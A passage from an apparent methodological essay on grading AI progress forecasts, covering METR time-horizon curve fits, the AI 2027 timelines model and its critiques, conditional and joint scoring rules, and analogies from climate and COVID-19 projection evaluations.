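A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the more steeply curved shapes probably wouldn't fit the early years. The analyst then refitted all four curves to the full record. Their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other, although the older systems produced a kink that smooth curves don't fit well. Korenblit fitted a bent line to allow for the kink. The bend fell in early 2024, and the line was nearly eight times as steep afterward. A procedure that weights models by how well they predict held-out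 results gave the bent line 64% of the weight against the straight one, which Korenblit called a lean, not a clear win.

The choice of curve affects these dates more than doubts about the measurement do. The reanalysis distinguishes an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from an 80% chance on a random task of that length. The second standard is stricter, because very hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Using it delays the 125-year date by 20 months under the linear curve and by 10 months under the quadratic. Switching from the quadratic to the linear curve delays the date by roughly three to three and a half years under either standard.

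The level of the 80% horizon is still disputed. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate is 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gives about 5 minutes on the stricter standard. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in the human times would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, but can't rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

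New data could distinguish the linear and quadratic curves before any model reaches a 125-year horizon. If a model reached a one-month horizon before March 2028, the date would fall outside the linear curve's interval but inside the quadratic curve's. The earlier estimate of September 2027 is before that cutoff, but it comes from METR's newer series, whose tasks differ from those behind the table.

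### The boundary depends on how the model is written

Clements and Hendry argue that whether a change counts as a structural break depends on the model as well as the world. In their example, the constants of a series change on a certain date. A model with one set of constants breaks on that date. A model with a switch that turns on then has the same constants throughout and doesn't break, but only someone who knew the date could have written it in advance.

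The split of the score also depends on the choice of model family. In the worked example, the family of straight lines had a structural error of 2.1 points and a parameter error of 8.8. Suppose the forecaster had instead used a model in which each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, and had set r to 1. The forecast and its score would have been the same. But this family includes the truth, r = 0.75, so the structural error would have been zero and all 10.9 points would have been parameter error.

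A workable convention is to count a quantity as a parameter only if the forecaster let it vary when calculating the interval, and to count everything held fixed as structure. A fixed number in a formula is then a structural assumption, even if it looks like a parameter.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, shows why the convention matters. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied its model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9 months), and runs until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, which Lifland put at 10 years of work. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady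 doublings, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more.

The 10% had no distribution. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, n doublings take T(1 − (1 − a)^n)/a months. Going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes about 16.3 doublings, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the time needed is:

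| Change in each doubling time | Months to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% longer | 168 |
| None | 73 |
| 5% shorter | 51 |
| 10% shorter | 37 |
| 15% shorter | 28 |

The model's interval covered only the first, second and fourth rows, and nothing in between. For someone who believed in acceleration but was unsure whether the figure was 5% or 15%, the interval did not include nearly two years of uncertainty.

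In a May 2025 update, Lifland gave the shortening a distribution. The median for this version of the model moved from 2027 to 2029, and the 80% interval moved from 2025–2039 to 2026–2052. The new interval is nearly twice as wide, but the update also changed when the acceleration starts and how AI speeds up research, so the extra width can't all be attributed to uncertainty about the 10%. The distribution also covers only uncertainty about the size of the shortening. Lifland later compared the difficulty of tasks of different lengths from his own experience, and his estimates implied that each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% shorter between weeks and years. If those estimates are right, no single percentage is correct, and the model would have a structural error whatever distribution the percentage had.

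### The dispute over AI 2027

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) made many complaints about the model, including the missing distribution. The central complaint concerned the accelerating curve, which reaches an infinite horizon after T/a months, here 45, whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

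titotal also fitted two accelerating curves with three constants each to the 11 data points METR had then published. They matched the past about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. A further graph showed six curves, each with a plausible argument for ignoring some of the data, and the dates they gave for a superhuman coder ranged from under a year away to never. Two of the six reached Jurkovic's lower threshold, a horizon of 1.5 months of work at 80% success, in mid-2026. That is about 250 hours, and the longest horizon METR had reported for a public system by November was 27 hours at 50% success. Both curves were therefore too fast, at least for released systems. The other four remain open.

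Another complaint exposed a real error. titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI tools in 2022 slowed research to about 0.6 times its normal speed, whereas Jurkovic believed they had sped it up slightly. The cause was a mistake in the code that estimated how much AI speeds up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code put research at 3.06 times its speed without AI, while the intended formula gave 1.87. Running a model backwards tests its form on years that have already happened, so it can reveal errors like this before the forecast outcome is known, although a model can pass the test and still fail later.

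AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing that mistake alone moved the median by nine months. Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted further corrections, and the group added a few small ones of its own. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group agreed that many curves fit the data and that its published argument for acceleration was underdeveloped.

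But it also concluded that acceleration had deserved more than 45%. Its main argument is that the horizon is defined by comparing AI with people, so a system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and growth has to be faster than exponential to reach infinity with a finite amount of computing power and research. It also argued that very long tasks depend on planning and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to the next, so later doublings should be easier. titotal doubted this for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks than long ones to learn from. The reply to the nanosecond test was that a system with so short a horizon would also be doubling more slowly, so the whole curve should shift to later dates.

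That answer deals with the nanosecond test, and the argument from infinite horizons is sound if such systems arrive. The argument shows that acceleration must come at some point, but it doesn't establish when it would start or support 10% in particular. The past data can't settle either question, as the four near-equal curves show. The grader should therefore score the shape of the curve as a judgement.

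The broader disagreement was about whether to publish such a model at all. titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on models that lack strong theory or testing, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that people have to decide anyway, and that someone considering law school who ignores AI forecasts is acting as if advanced AI were far off. It also argued that combining a model with intuition is better than using intuition alone, and that others can correct a published model.

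The code correction supports that last point, since titotal found the fault by working through the group's published method and code. This is a reason to publish the model, but not to trust its interval. Even the best available forecast can have an 80% range that contains the outcome much less than 80% of the time. The group's later work moved in the direction of the criticism. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 models had. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) favors extrapolating how much AI speeds up coding, partly because the assumption of acceleration matters much less there than for time horizons.

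### What a forecaster can claim after a miss

After a miss, a forecaster may say they had doubted the model all along. Doubt about one's own probabilities is second-order uncertainty. A forecaster could try to report it by publishing a range of possible probabilities, with a weight on each, instead of a single probability, but it is hard to find a score that rewards honest weights.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) studied machine-learning systems trained to report this kind of doubt. One common method averages an ordinary prediction penalty over the range of probabilities the system reports. If a coin lands heads in three of four tosses, the report with the lowest penalty puts all its weight on a 75% chance of heads. The system therefore reports complete certainty about that chance, however few tosses it has seen. Adding a second penalty for narrow ranges favors wider ones, but the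 designer picks the size of that penalty, and that size largely determines how much doubt the system reports.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for any reasonable rule that would do better, both for choices between categories and for numerical outcomes, and concluded that there seems to be none. A short calculation shows the obstacle. Let Q be the forecaster's real weights over the possible distributions p, R the report and L(R, y) the penalty when the outcome is y. The expected penalty is

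$$E_{p\sim Q}\Big[\sum_y p(y)\,L(R,y)\Big] = \sum_y \bar p(y)\,L(R,y)$$

where p̄ is the average of the distributions under Q. The weights have disappeared, apart from their average. Two forecasters with the same average expect the same penalty from any given report, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer the truth. A rule can still be proper if it scores only the average, but then it gives no reward for describing the doubt correctly. Bengs and colleagues explain that a score compares the report with an outcome, when judging it would take a sample of true probabilities, and nobody ever observes those.

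Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance that a horizon will exceed 100 hours. The first is sure that 10% is right. The second thinks there is a 90% chance that the trend will hold, which would make the probability 1%, and a 10% chance that it will break, which would make it 91%. Both get a log penalty of 2.3 if the horizon exceeds 100 hours and 0.1 if it doesn't. If it does, the first can blame bad luck and the second a broken trend, but their identical scores are not evidence for either explanation.

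The grader has to test such accounts against other evidence, including refits, break tests and rival curves. A forecaster who expects to give one can publish it beforehand as a separate forecast, for example a 10% chance that the doubling time will leave a stated range by a stated date. That forecast has an outcome, so an ordinary proper score applies. A joint forecast of several questions would also distinguish the two forecasters, because one of them expects the surprises to occur together.

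Lifland and Jurkovic published their weights on steady, accelerating and slowing growth, which helps separate parameter error from structural error. But they gave no rule for deciding which of the three had happened. Even with a rule, a grader would need several more years of horizon data to tell apart curves as close as the four in the reanalysis.

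## Score forecasts that depend on a condition

A forecaster who states a condition in advance is in a better position than one who finds it after a miss. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to time horizons if OpenAI's compute grew only as fast as the company itself projected. Systems would reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. That date depends on three conditions:

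| Condition | In this forecast | What a grader can do |
|---|---|---|
| An event | Compute growth slows, from about 2028 | Score the forecast if the event happens and void it otherwise |
| An input value | The compute OpenAI uses each year for training and experiments | Put the real figure into the formula and score again |
| An assumption | Compute, and not research labor, limits how fast algorithms improve | Nothing, unless the forecaster replaces it with an event |

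A grader can use records such as company accounts or chip sales to check a condition about an event or an input value, without looking at the time horizon. No such record shows whether the model is right, so to check that condition the grader needs a test that the forecaster named beforehand, such as the stated range for the doubling time suggested earlier.

### Voiding a forecast

To void a forecast is to record no penalty for it. Let C be the event, π the probability that it happens, and Q_C what the forecaster believes about the outcome given C. If the forecaster publishes P, the expected penalty is

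$$\pi\,S(P,Q_C) + (1-\pi)\times 0$$

The forecast doesn't change π, so the forecaster does best by choosing the P that minimizes S(P, Q_C). Under a proper rule, that P is Q_C. The rule therefore stays proper, and would do so with any fixed number in place of the zero. But the incentive to forecast carefully is weak when the condition is unlikely. If π is 5%, a careless forecast that would add two points to the penalty when scored adds only 0.1 on average.

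It helps to ask for the probability of the event as well. Under the log score, the two penalties add up to the penalty for a joint forecast:

$$-\ln P(C) - \ln p(x\mid C) = -\ln p(x, C)$$

Suppose someone forecasts horizons "if compute growth doesn't slow" and gives a slowdown a 5% chance. If compute growth does slow, the grader voids the horizon forecast, but the forecaster still loses 3.0 points for thinking a slowdown so unlikely.

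The argument for propriety fails if the forecaster can influence π. METR's chart helped to start a campaign for a slowdown, so a widely read forecast of what happens "if compute keeps growing" could help to stop that growth. Suppose an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 2.0 if scored and a 50% chance of being scored. An exaggerated forecast has an expected penalty of 2.4 if scored, but it alarms enough people to cut the chance of scoring to 40%. The overall expected penalty is then 1.00 for the honest forecast and 0.96 for the exaggerated one. Raising the penalty for a void forecast doesn't solve this, because a high enough penalty gives forecasters a reason to make the condition come true. Staff at an AI company may have a say in how much compute it buys, so they shouldn't compete on questions that depend on its purchases.

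Voiding can also distort forecasts if the condition carries information about the outcome. Suppose a question on the longest horizon of 2026 becomes void if METR can't measure it, and METR can't measure anything above 16 hours. A forecaster with a median of 20 hours and a 90% interval of 10 to 40 gives a 30% chance to outcomes below 16 hours. Only those outcomes are scored, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing a median of about 13 hours and giving no probability to anything above 16. The rule is still proper for the horizon conditional on METR being able to measure it, but few readers want that conditional forecast.

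### "Given that" and "if we made it so"

A condition can also be informative because it shares a cause with the outcome. Suppose a forecaster sees two ways for compute growth to slow next year. There is a 15% chance that investors withdraw because new systems disappoint them, in which case the horizon would be about 40 hours. There is a 5% chance that a power shortage slows construction, in which case the horizon would be about 120 hours, because nothing would be wrong with the systems themselves. If a slowdown happens, there is a 75% chance that disappointment caused it, so the conditional forecast should put that much of its weight around 40 hours.

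A government considering a cap on compute needs a different number, the forecast for a slowdown it imposes. A cap resembles the power shortage, so that forecast is about 120 hours. If a grader scores it as a forecast given that a slowdown occurs, it will score badly three times in four. With a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, its log penalty for an outcome of 40 hours is almost five points higher than the penalty for the 75% forecast.

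The two answers agree only if the cause of the condition is unrelated to the outcome, as when a lottery decides whether the condition occurs. A grader who wants to score answers to the government's question should therefore count only slowdowns with unrelated causes, and list those causes in advance. Otherwise the grader can score only the "given that" answer, and should label the score that way.

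### Correcting an input

When a forecast depends on an input value, the grader needs the published formula. The grader keeps the formula and its constants fixed, scores the original forecast, then recomputes the forecast with the actual input and scores it again. The drop in the penalty is the part due to input error. The remaining penalty comes from chance, parameter error, structural error and measurement error.

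In the earlier example of an input error, the formula gives 20 hours for the compute that the forecaster expected and 40 for the compute that developers really used. With a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, the log penalties for two possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Forecast input (20 hours) | Real input (40 hours) | Input error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 21 hours | 0.0 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

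If the outcome is 48 hours, the formula was good and the compute forecast was bad. If it is 21 hours, the original forecast was almost perfect, but only because errors in the formula and the compute forecast cancelled. The negative input error shows that they cancelled. Without the correction, the grader would have wrongly credited the formula.

Forecasters who give a range for compute publish a wider distribution for the horizon, and the corrected forecast should exclude that extra width. If uncertainty about compute contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and scatter around the formula contributes 0.4, the published forecast has a standard deviation of 0.64 and the corrected one 0.4. Keeping the wider distribution would make the formula's prediction look less precise than it was.

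### Past climate projections

Climate scientists have the same problem, because a model of the climate needs a forecast of emissions, which depend on economics and politics. Models turn emissions into forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that drives warming. In 2020 Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 against the temperatures that followed. They first compared warming per year, as any reader of the projections would. Then they compared warming per unit of forcing, which removes most of the effect of a bad emissions forecast without anyone having to run the old models again. They also calculated a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than forecasting no change:

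| | Warming per year | Warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Projections consistent with observations | 10 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Average skill | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hansen's 1988 Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen's 1988 Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Mitchell's 1970 projection | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Critics have attacked James Hansen's Scenario B, the "most plausible" of the three he presented, because it overestimated later warming by about 54%. But the scenario also assumed that climate forcing would rise 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 to correct for this leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

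Five projections passed only after the correction, and Mitchell's passed only before it. Several models of the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere responds to forcing at once, which ignored the heat the oceans absorb and made the models too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors offset each other, as in the 21-hour case above.

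The rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections probably overstates the improvement. Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent if the 95% interval for its difference from the observations included zero, which is more likely when the interval is wider. The real forcing is an estimate, and adding its uncertainty widened many of the intervals. The range for the skill of Mitchell's projection, for example, was 0.69 to 0.99 before the correction and −0.26 to 0.90 after it. Average skill, which doesn't increase just because intervals are wider, didn't change.

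The shortcut of dividing by forcing doesn't work for Scenario C, whose forcing was roughly constant after 2000 while real forcing kept rising. The climate responds to forcing with a delay, so warming per unit of forcing isn't comparable between two paths that are so different. Running the model again with the real forcing would avoid this problem.

### COVID-19 scenarios

Epidemiologists at the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub wrote down their conditions before making projections. Each round had four scenarios, which usually combined two assumptions about one factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two about another, such as a new variant. Between four and nine teams then projected weekly cases, hospitalizations and deaths for each scenario, up to a year ahead. The Hub distinguished these projections, which describe what would happen if a scenario came true, from ordinary forecasts of what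 will happen.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) applied both methods of handling conditions in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. Once an unforeseen variant accounted for half of US infections, they voided the rest of the round, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they compared the scenarios' assumptions with actual vaccination figures and variant properties, and kept the closest scenario or scenarios. That left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

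Even there, the Hub's combined 95% intervals contained only 78% to 80% of outcomes, and a typical team's contained about 40%. Scenarios that missed reality therefore can't explain all of the overconfidence. In two rounds in 2021, the assumptions about how easily the Delta variant spread were sound, but the projections still missed the timing and size of its wave and scored worse than in any other period. Among other things, the teams had not expected vaccine protection to fade so quickly.

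Howerton and colleagues also tested whether the closest scenarios had the best scores, as they should if the models are good. They did in 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the others, the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons.

Choosing the scenario afterwards gives scenario projections an advantage over an ordinary forecast, which is a single attempt. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the models again with the observed values. Graders of AI forecasts should also expect to lack data on some conditions. In Howerton and colleagues' evaluation, the scenarios varied 28 assumptions, and the evaluators had no suitable data for nine of them, including how far people complied with restrictions. Forecasters should name the data that will settle whether each condition was met.

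### The grading of AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario gave dated numbers for many quantities, including compute. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared them with events up to early 2026. For each number, the group calculated a pace multiplier, which is 1 if the world kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. The scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, about six months after publication, so the multiplier for this number was roughly a third.

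Overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Compute was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest single training run. The group's best guess was that no company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it couldn't be sure because companies disclose so little.

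If compute kept pace with the scenario but benchmark scores did not, most of the error lies in what the scenario expected a given amount of compute to achieve, and replacing its compute forecast with the real figure would remove little of that error. The scenario also overestimated how much AI speeds up research, but mainly because the group's starting estimate, for early 2025, was too high.

A forecast can also be too slow even when its condition holds. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argued that four drivers of AI progress would all keep working through 2028, and gave numbers for what a continued trend would mean by the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that all four had kept working so far and that progress was faster than his numbers implied.

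A pace multiplier is useful for updating a scenario, as the AI Futures Project did. At 65% of the original pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. The group then allowed for an expected slowdown in compute and hiring, which moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

The multiplier isn't a proper score, though. It ignores the probability a forecaster gave the scenario, so someone who said 5% and someone who said 90% would get the same multiplier. It also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a grader penalizes forecasters by the distance of their multiplier from 1. The penalty for an overestimate can't exceed 1, but the penalty for an underestimate has no limit. If a benchmark is equally likely to rise by 10 points or by 30, someone who predicts 20 gets a multiplier of 0.5 or 1.5, for an average penalty of 1/2.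 Someone who predicts 30 gets a multiplier of 1/3 or 1, for an average penalty of 1/3.

The average also depends on how the grader groups the predictions. Grouped by category, the mean and median ranged from 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because seven of them concerned compute. AI Futures Project preferred the categories because most of its uncertainty was about what a given amount of compute would achieve. That is sensible, but a grader should choose the grouping before seeing the outcomes.

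Even the choice of predicted curve changed the result. METR's 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. Scoring the graph is right for judging what readers saw, but scoring the corrected run is a better test of the model.

In July, after later data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who wrote the grading, raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR's estimates are right, one measure was five months ahead of AI 2027 by November. That measure is how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic.

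### The inputs to biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the best-known AI forecast built from explicit inputs. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly. She then forecast when a developer could afford it, given the price of compute, willingness to spend and improvements in algorithms.

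In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, of whom 31 or 32 answered each question on inputs. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, set their median answers beside Cotra's:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
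|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute a task needs, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Some of the gaps come from the questions. The tournament asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The tournament also measured algorithms only on image classification. A grader should check that the forecaster predicted the same quantity that the formula uses.

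By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had exceeded both forecasts of operations per dollar, with Cotra's the closer. The cost of the largest training run had also passed the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, and the costliest run is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 looks too high. But she expected the most expensive run to be an unreleased one costing two to eight times as much, which outsiders can't check. The cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, doubling about once a year, faster than either forecast. However, both forecast doubling times cover several decades, and three years is too short to judge them.

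The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the real rate at about 200% a year, while Cotra assumed 30%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies the effect of each unit of compute by 3.7, and 200% a year multiplies it by 243. The second figure is about 65 times the first, a gap equal to more than three years of growth in compute at the real rate of 3.6 times a year. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this input, and she relied mainly on one study of image classifiers.

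Changing only the model's inputs shows how much they matter. With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that enough compute is available by 2050 falls from about 46% to 20%, and the median date for transformative AI moves from 2050 to about 2090. When John Crox put Epoch AI's later figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030. Neither shift can be counted as input error yet, because the event hasn't happened and there are no scores to compare. But the inputs have outcomes, so a grader can score them now. Cotra used single values for several inputs, so the grader can only measure how far those values were from the outcomes. If she had used distributions, the grader could also check whether she had allowed for algorithms improving this fast.

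No tournament question covered the compute that transformative AI would require, and nobody can observe that figure in advance. The superforecasters' other answers suggest they didn't accept the model's assumption about it. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of enough compute by 2070, but when asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by then. If enough compute always led to transformative AI when the model was right, they could consistently have given the model at most about an 11% chance of being right. The 35% is conditional on an assumption they seem to have rejected, so a grader shouldn't score it as their forecast.

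### Time horizons if compute slows

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues comes with a formula and a web tool that turns any path of compute into a path of time horizons, so a grader will be able to correct its input. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and that the efficiency improves with the compute that developers use for experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, and the horizon is a power of effective compute, then

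$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

where growth is the slope on a logarithmic axis. If compute growth halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

This claim is about what would happen "if we made it so", and part of it has had a fair test. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each include several model sizes trained with the same method, so compute varies while algorithms stay almost fixed. The horizon rose with compute along roughly the same line in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because the line flattened somewhat at the top. Allowing for that flattening delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. The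 comparison also can't test whether more compute for experiments produces better algorithms.

The slowdown isn't due until about 2028, so the 2033 date can't be scored yet, but a grader can already check the formula. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold each year. In OpenAI's past data, compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so the formula would need compute to grow about tenfold a year too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. Cheaper chips add to that, but compute per dollar would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to close the gap. The comparison is rough, since it mixes two companies and the 3.6 months includes METR's newer tasks, but a bad compute forecast doesn't look like the main problem.

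A more likely explanation is the assumption that compute alone limits research. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The formula has no term for research done by AI. Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast conditional on there being no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster without needing more compute, but they gave no threshold for it. A grader therefore can't tell whether a doubled pace at one company counts as one, or whether the forecast should be void. A threshold set in 2025, such as AI speeding up research by 50% at any leading developer, would have settled the question.

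## Allow for misses that share one cause

Suppose a forecaster publishes intervals for ten AI benchmarks, and all ten scores come out above their intervals. If developers adopted a new training method that year and it raised every score, all ten misses come from one failure to foresee that method. Similarly, Epoch AI tested for acceleration and found that the arrival of reasoning models coincided with a one-off jump on three of its four measures.

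### How closely benchmarks move together

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single axis explained 79% of the variance. One axis also explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and 75% in ten benchmarks across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). However, in the 19-model study, a programming benchmark and a test of hard general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04, although some of that study's correlations are based on as few as five models.

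These figures probably overstate the problem for a grader, who needs to know whether the forecast errors are correlated. Newer systems score higher on nearly everything, and a trend forecast already allows for that. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the leading factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. Zhu also cites Ryan Kearns's study of another leaderboard, in which removing the effect of model scale lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

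A correlation of about 0.5 between forecast errors is therefore a reasonable working figure. It may be too low, because these adjustments use the trend as it turned out, which forecasters don't know in advance. An unforeseen change in the trend can make many forecasts miss at once.

### Twenty intervals and one surprise

If a forecaster publishes twenty calibrated 90% intervals and the outcomes are independent, the chance of six or more misses is

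$$\sum_{k=6}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.011$$

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a change in training method that affects every benchmark. If it happens, each interval misses 73% of the time, and otherwise 3% of the time. Each interval still has a 10% chance of missing, because 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.10. The number of misses behaves very differently:

| Misses among twenty intervals | Independent outcomes | One shared cause |
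|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 49% |
| One to five | 87% | 41% |
| Six or more | 1.1% | 10% |
| Ten or more | 0.0007% | 9.9% |

Six or more misses are nine times as likely as before. This result doesn't depend much on the shared cause being all-or-nothing. If the errors instead follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the chance of six or more misses is again about 10%. Eight misses out of twenty would be almost conclusive evidence of overconfidence if the outcomes were independent, but they are much weaker evidence when the misses can share a cause.

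The forecaster in this example also looks too cautious in most years, because the intervals are widened to allow for a break. When no break occurs, 97% of them contain their outcomes.

The effective sample size measures how much evidence such a set contains. If n quantities have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff, the variance of the average of n_eff independent quantities, gives

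$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

For n = 20 and r = 0.5, the effective size is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

The r in the formula must be the correlation between the quantities the grader averages. In the example with a shared cause, the correlation between misses is 0.49, so the twenty intervals count as about 1.9 independent ones for judging coverage. In the bell-curve version, the correlation is 0.5 between errors but only about 0.16 between misses, so the twenty intervals count as about five for judging coverage and 1.9 for judging whether the forecasts were too low on average.

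A forecaster can't use a shared cause to excuse every bad year, because the 10% chance of such a change is itself a forecast. If these changes happen in three years out of five, the forecaster was overconfident that they wouldn't, even though the misses within each year share a cause.

### The Metaculus track record

Metaculus, which combines the predictions of thousands of forecasters, analysed its record on AI after a critic called its performance on yes-or-no questions "near chance". It graded 64 resolved yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The community's score was 0.207, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Metaculus graded 88 numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is also better. The community's score was 0.096, against 0.172 for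 spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range.

Metaculus then simulated the 64 questions, letting each resolve independently with the probability the community had given it. A perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the record could not rule out perfect calibration. Shared causes would usually spread the simulated scores more widely and move that share towards a half. The conclusion therefore still holds, but mostly because dependent questions provide even less evidence about calibration than the simulation implies. Shared causes can also narrow the spread. If fast progress makes both an 80% question and a 20% question resolve as yes, one score improves and the other worsens, so the changes partly cancel.

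The independence assumption matters more for the claim that the community beat the baselines. Metaculus resampled the numerical questions and found less than a 0.1% chance that luck would bring the community's score down to the baseline. Resampling single questions also treats them as independent. If the questions' scores have a correlation of just 0.1, 88 questions carry only as much information as about nine independent ones, and a 0.1% chance becomes roughly 16%. The 16% is a worst case, because Metaculus gave only an upper limit and its questions covered laws, funding and company strategy as well as capabilities. The community probably did beat the baseline, but this is much less certain than the analysis suggests.

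### Ask for joint forecasts

Separate scores can't show whether a forecaster expected the misses to come together. As *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) explains, scoring rules for single outcomes can't detect dependence between them. The remedy is to ask for a joint forecast, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes, and to score the combination that occurs. The log score extends directly:

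$$\text{LogS}(P;x_1,\dots,x_n) = -\ln p(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Suppose two forecasters publish the same twenty intervals. One thinks the misses are independent, and the other believes in the shared cause described above. Their joint penalties for particular patterns of hits and misses are:

| Misses | Independent misses expected | Shared cause expected |
|---|---|---|
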